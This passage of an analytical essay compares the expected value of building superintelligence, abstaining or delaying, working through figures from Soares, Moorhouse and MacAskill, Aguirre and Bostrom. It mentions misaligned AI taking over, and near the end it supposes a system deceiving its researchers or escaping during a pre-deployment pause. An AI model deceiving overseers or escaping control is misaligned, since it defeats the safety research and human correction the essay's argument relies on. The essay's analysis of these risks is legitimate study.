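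He therefore gives a weight of 0.2 to humans keeping control, 0.5 to evolved aliens taking over and 0.3 to misaligned alien-built AI taking over. Multiplying these weights by his odds for each case gives his overall estimate for the unassisted scenario. For a Weak Utopia, the sum is

0.2 × 50/73 + 0.5 × 1/92 + 0.3 × 0 ≈ 14.2%.

| Outcome | If humans keep control | Overall | Overall, as rounded odds |
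|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 13.7% | 3.3% | 1 |
| Weak Utopia | 68.5% | 14.2% | 5 |
| Pretty Good | 2.7% | 22.3% | 7 |
| Conscious Meh | 6.8% | 15.2% | 5 |
| Unconscious Meh | 6.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Weak Dystopia | 1.4% | 3.0% | 1 |

The last column matches the row in Soares's essay. The overall figures are much worse than those for human control because Soares expects humans to lose their region of space, not because he expects them to ruin it.

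### Whether giving up would be "orders of magnitude worse"

Soares's default guess is that giving up on superintelligence altogether would make the future "orders of magnitude worse" than it would be with fully aligned superintelligence. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the phrase suggests a future at least 100 times worse. His odds don't support this as a claim about expected value. A Strong Utopia realises at least 95% of the future's potential, so if we ignore dystopias and count every other outcome as worthless, the expected share of that potential is still at least

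- 0.95 × 10/73 ≈ 13% if humans keep control, and
- 0.95 × 1/33 ≈ 3% overall.

That makes the unassisted future at most about eight times worse in the first case and about 35 times worse in the second. Weak Utopias would narrow the gap. If a typical one realised half the potential, the expected share with human control would be about 47%.

Counting dystopias would widen the gap between the 13% and the 3%. If a typical Weak Dystopia were as bad as the best future is good, the 13% would fall to about 12%, but the 3% would fall to slightly below zero. Soares doesn't say how bad a typical one would be, so the overall figure is much less certain than the one for human control.

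The phrase is easier to defend as a claim about typical outcomes. If one lottery ticket in 33 wins £1 million, a ticket is worth about £30,000 on average, though nearly all holders get nothing. Similarly, the median outcome in Soares's overall row is one of the two kinds of "Meh", though the average is at least 3%. With human control, the median outcome is a Weak Utopia. If that were worth a thousandth of the potential, the typical future would be orders of magnitude worse than the best one, but the expected value would not be orders of magnitude lower.

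Like the future of the aliens who lose most of the potential value, a human future without superintelligence could still be wonderful to live in. But a contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* suggests that even our world without any harm or pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible.

Soares also says that limiting human intelligence closes off "a huge fraction of potential value". If it always closed off more than 5%, no unassisted future could be a Strong Utopia, yet he gives this outcome a 14% chance. He may think that humans could sometimes recover the lost value, since he imagines an absurdly large number of them cooperating, very slowly, to do what a superintelligence would have done. But his numbers are rough, and lowering the 14% would also remove the tension.

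### How hard the best futures are to reach

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons for a lower estimate of what a human future would be worth. They define a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half the value of the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They then ask how common such futures would be if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best.

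They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature thrives and animals hardly suffer. Most people would probably regard this as close to ideal, but such a society might still treat digital minds as property, ban the most valuable experiences because they seemed unnatural, or be far too small. Its citizens could be happy despite any of these mistakes. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value is proportional to the resources people use well, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible.

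Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score on each factor is 0.5, but with five factors the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, compared with 0.48 at the 99.9th. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that none of these factors can be negative, so the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing.

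Someone might reply that value has an upper limit, and that a fairly modest future could get close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this helps less than it seems to.

- If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, humanity contributes so little that value still rises almost in proportion to the resources we use.
- If the limit applies to what humanity adds, with separate limits for good and bad things, a single star system's worth of bad things could cost an otherwise splendid civilisation more than half of its value.
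- If the view subtracts bad things from good ones before applying the limit, great futures are fairly easy to reach. But a million galaxies of good things and a million of bad ones would then be worth nothing, and adding one happy solar system would make the whole future mostly great.

They find this last result hard to believe, so they conclude that the target is probably narrow. But people can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought gives the example of aircraft, which are common even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies. Soares's 14% is plausible only if unassisted humans would want the best future and be able to work out what it is. He doubts their ability more than their goodwill, pointing out that people can hold fewer than ten items in working memory.

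### Keeping AI as a tool

People could refuse to build superintelligence and still have advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments block the development of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. They would do this through limits on computing power, strict liability for the most dangerous systems and regulation that rises with risk. Developers would keep making "tool AI", such as a system that excels at predicting how a drug will behave while people run the research programme.

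In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he claims "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping there. He argues that medicine doesn't need a million digital geniuses if AI can bring out the talents of existing scientists. He accepts that cures for all diseases would take longer to arrive, and considers this a real drawback.

The apparent conflict between Aguirre's claim and *No Easy Eutopia* comes from their different standards. Aguirre asks how much of what people want could come from tools, while Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much of the future's possible value people would achieve. Hardly anyone today longs for distant galaxies full of happy strangers. If those galaxies contain most of the possible value, people could get nearly everything they want while missing almost all the value a total utilitarian hopes for.

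A world with tool AI should also do better than Soares's unassisted humans, at least if the tools stay under control. Soares says the value of the unassisted scenario depends a lot on how much AI assistance it allows. He and Aguirre both support delay, and Aguirre doesn't ask for a permanent ban. Aguirre thinks humanity might eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. He wants humanity as a whole to make that decision.

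### Build, abstain or delay

To compare the options, let a future with aligned superintelligence be worth 1, one with misaligned superintelligence 0, and permanent abstention v. If p is the chance that AI built now would be aligned, then building now is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Building therefore beats abstaining only if p is greater than v. The table gives this break-even chance under several assumptions.

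| Assumption about the future without superintelligence | v, the chance of alignment needed to justify building |
|---|---|
| Soares's overall odds, counting only Strong Utopias | 3% |
| The same, if humans keep control | 13% |
| The same with human control, if a typical Weak Utopia is worth 0.5 | 47% |
| A guaranteed common-sense utopia, if value has no limit | 0.01% |
| A guaranteed common-sense utopia, if value has a low upper limit | 80% |

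The last two rows use illustrative figures from Moorhouse and MacAskill. They consider someone who splits her confidence equally among three views, one without an upper limit and two with one. Averaging the three gives a break-even chance of about 53%. But they warn that there are other ways to average moral views, and that the choice of method can change which option looks best.

So pessimism about unassisted humans is a reason to gamble on superintelligence, as is Bentham's Bulldog's pessimism about unguided worlds. If Soares literally means that abstaining would be 100 times worse, he should prefer even a 2% chance of aligned superintelligence to abstaining. Optimism about misaligned AI also favours building. If misaligned AI is worth u, building beats abstaining when p + (1 − p)u is greater than v. Someone who accepted Christiano's guess of 25% for u and put v at 13% would have to build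 even if alignment were impossible. The calculation counts only how much value the future contains, so it ignores the rights of people whom the AI might kill.

Neither Soares nor Christiano recommends such a gamble, because people may be able to wait. Nick Bostrom gave the standard argument for waiting in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He argues that because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay would waste only a tiny share of their resources, even though every second before we settle the stars loses an enormous amount of energy that could have supported happy lives. He estimates that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. For example, if the resources will last a billion years, ten million years is 1% of that time.

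Suppose that p is now 20% and v is 13%, and that a century of research would raise p to 60%. Suppose also that the delay has a 10% chance of becoming permanent and a 10% chance of ending in some other total catastrophe. Its value is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.49,

compared with 0.2 for building now and 0.13 for abstaining. The lost century reduces this by only about one part in ten million. Delay would still beat building now if research raised p to just 24%. It can also beat abstaining because people who wait can still decide not to build. If research showed that alignment was hopeless, they would have lost little by finding out.

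These numbers hold only if somebody can enforce the delay. In 2022, the most promising way Soares had heard of to stop the spread of dangerous AI was to use one of the first powerful systems to do it. People would have to align at least that system. In their 2025 book, he and Yudkowsky call instead for a global ban on advanced AI and the computers it needs. Aguirre thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

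A delay can also go wrong in ways that a 10% allowance may not cover. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many of them. Development might move to less scrupulous countries or secret military projects, and the controls needed to prevent this might lead towards totalitarian rule. Hardware might keep improving during a pause, so AI progress might be explosive once the pause ended. A pause meant to be temporary might become permanent, because each generation of leaders might prefer to leave the risk to the next.

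### The people who would die waiting

*Astronomical Waste* mainly considers all the people who might ever live. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He says that for them, building superintelligence is more like having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that aligned superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everybody at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

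(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This compares launching immediately with never launching. When people can wait for safety research, the acceptable risk is much lower. It follows from Bostrom's simplest timing model that they should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. At that point, another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, but people would lose about as much because some of them would die during the year. Starting from a risk of 50%, they should wait about nine years.

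Someone who counts all possible future people would wait much longer. If each year of delay loses a billionth of the future's potential and research continues at the same rate, she should wait about 170 years. If there were also a 0.1% chance each year of an unrelated catastrophe that ended everything, she should wait only about 38 years and launch at a risk of just under 1%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) studies a similar trade-off and is surprised by how easily it can be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He notes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks.

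People alive today also have conflicting interests. In Bostrom's model, if launching superintelligence now carries a 50% risk of catastrophe and that risk falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live five more years should want to launch immediately, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain. He grants that a grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchild's sake, but a young man might equally want to hurry for his grandmother's sake.

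In his more detailed models, he assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The best course in these models is often to move quickly until such a system exists, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on researchers being able to study the system safely before anyone deploys it. If the system could deceive them or escape during the pause, much of the danger would come before the pause could help.

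The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient can accept a dangerous operation for herself, but whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who would rather live out their remaining 40 years. In the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader worried that people would quote the calculation as a general case for developing AI faster. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't call this perspective correct all things considered, but it might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament".

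Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written about the risks of AI, is less forgiving. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and in some of his models the best choice when the risk is high is to wait for years. But he advises moving quickly until the system exists, and Häggström's criticism is strongest against that advice, because a company that hurries to build a system may be unwilling or unable to pause once it has one.
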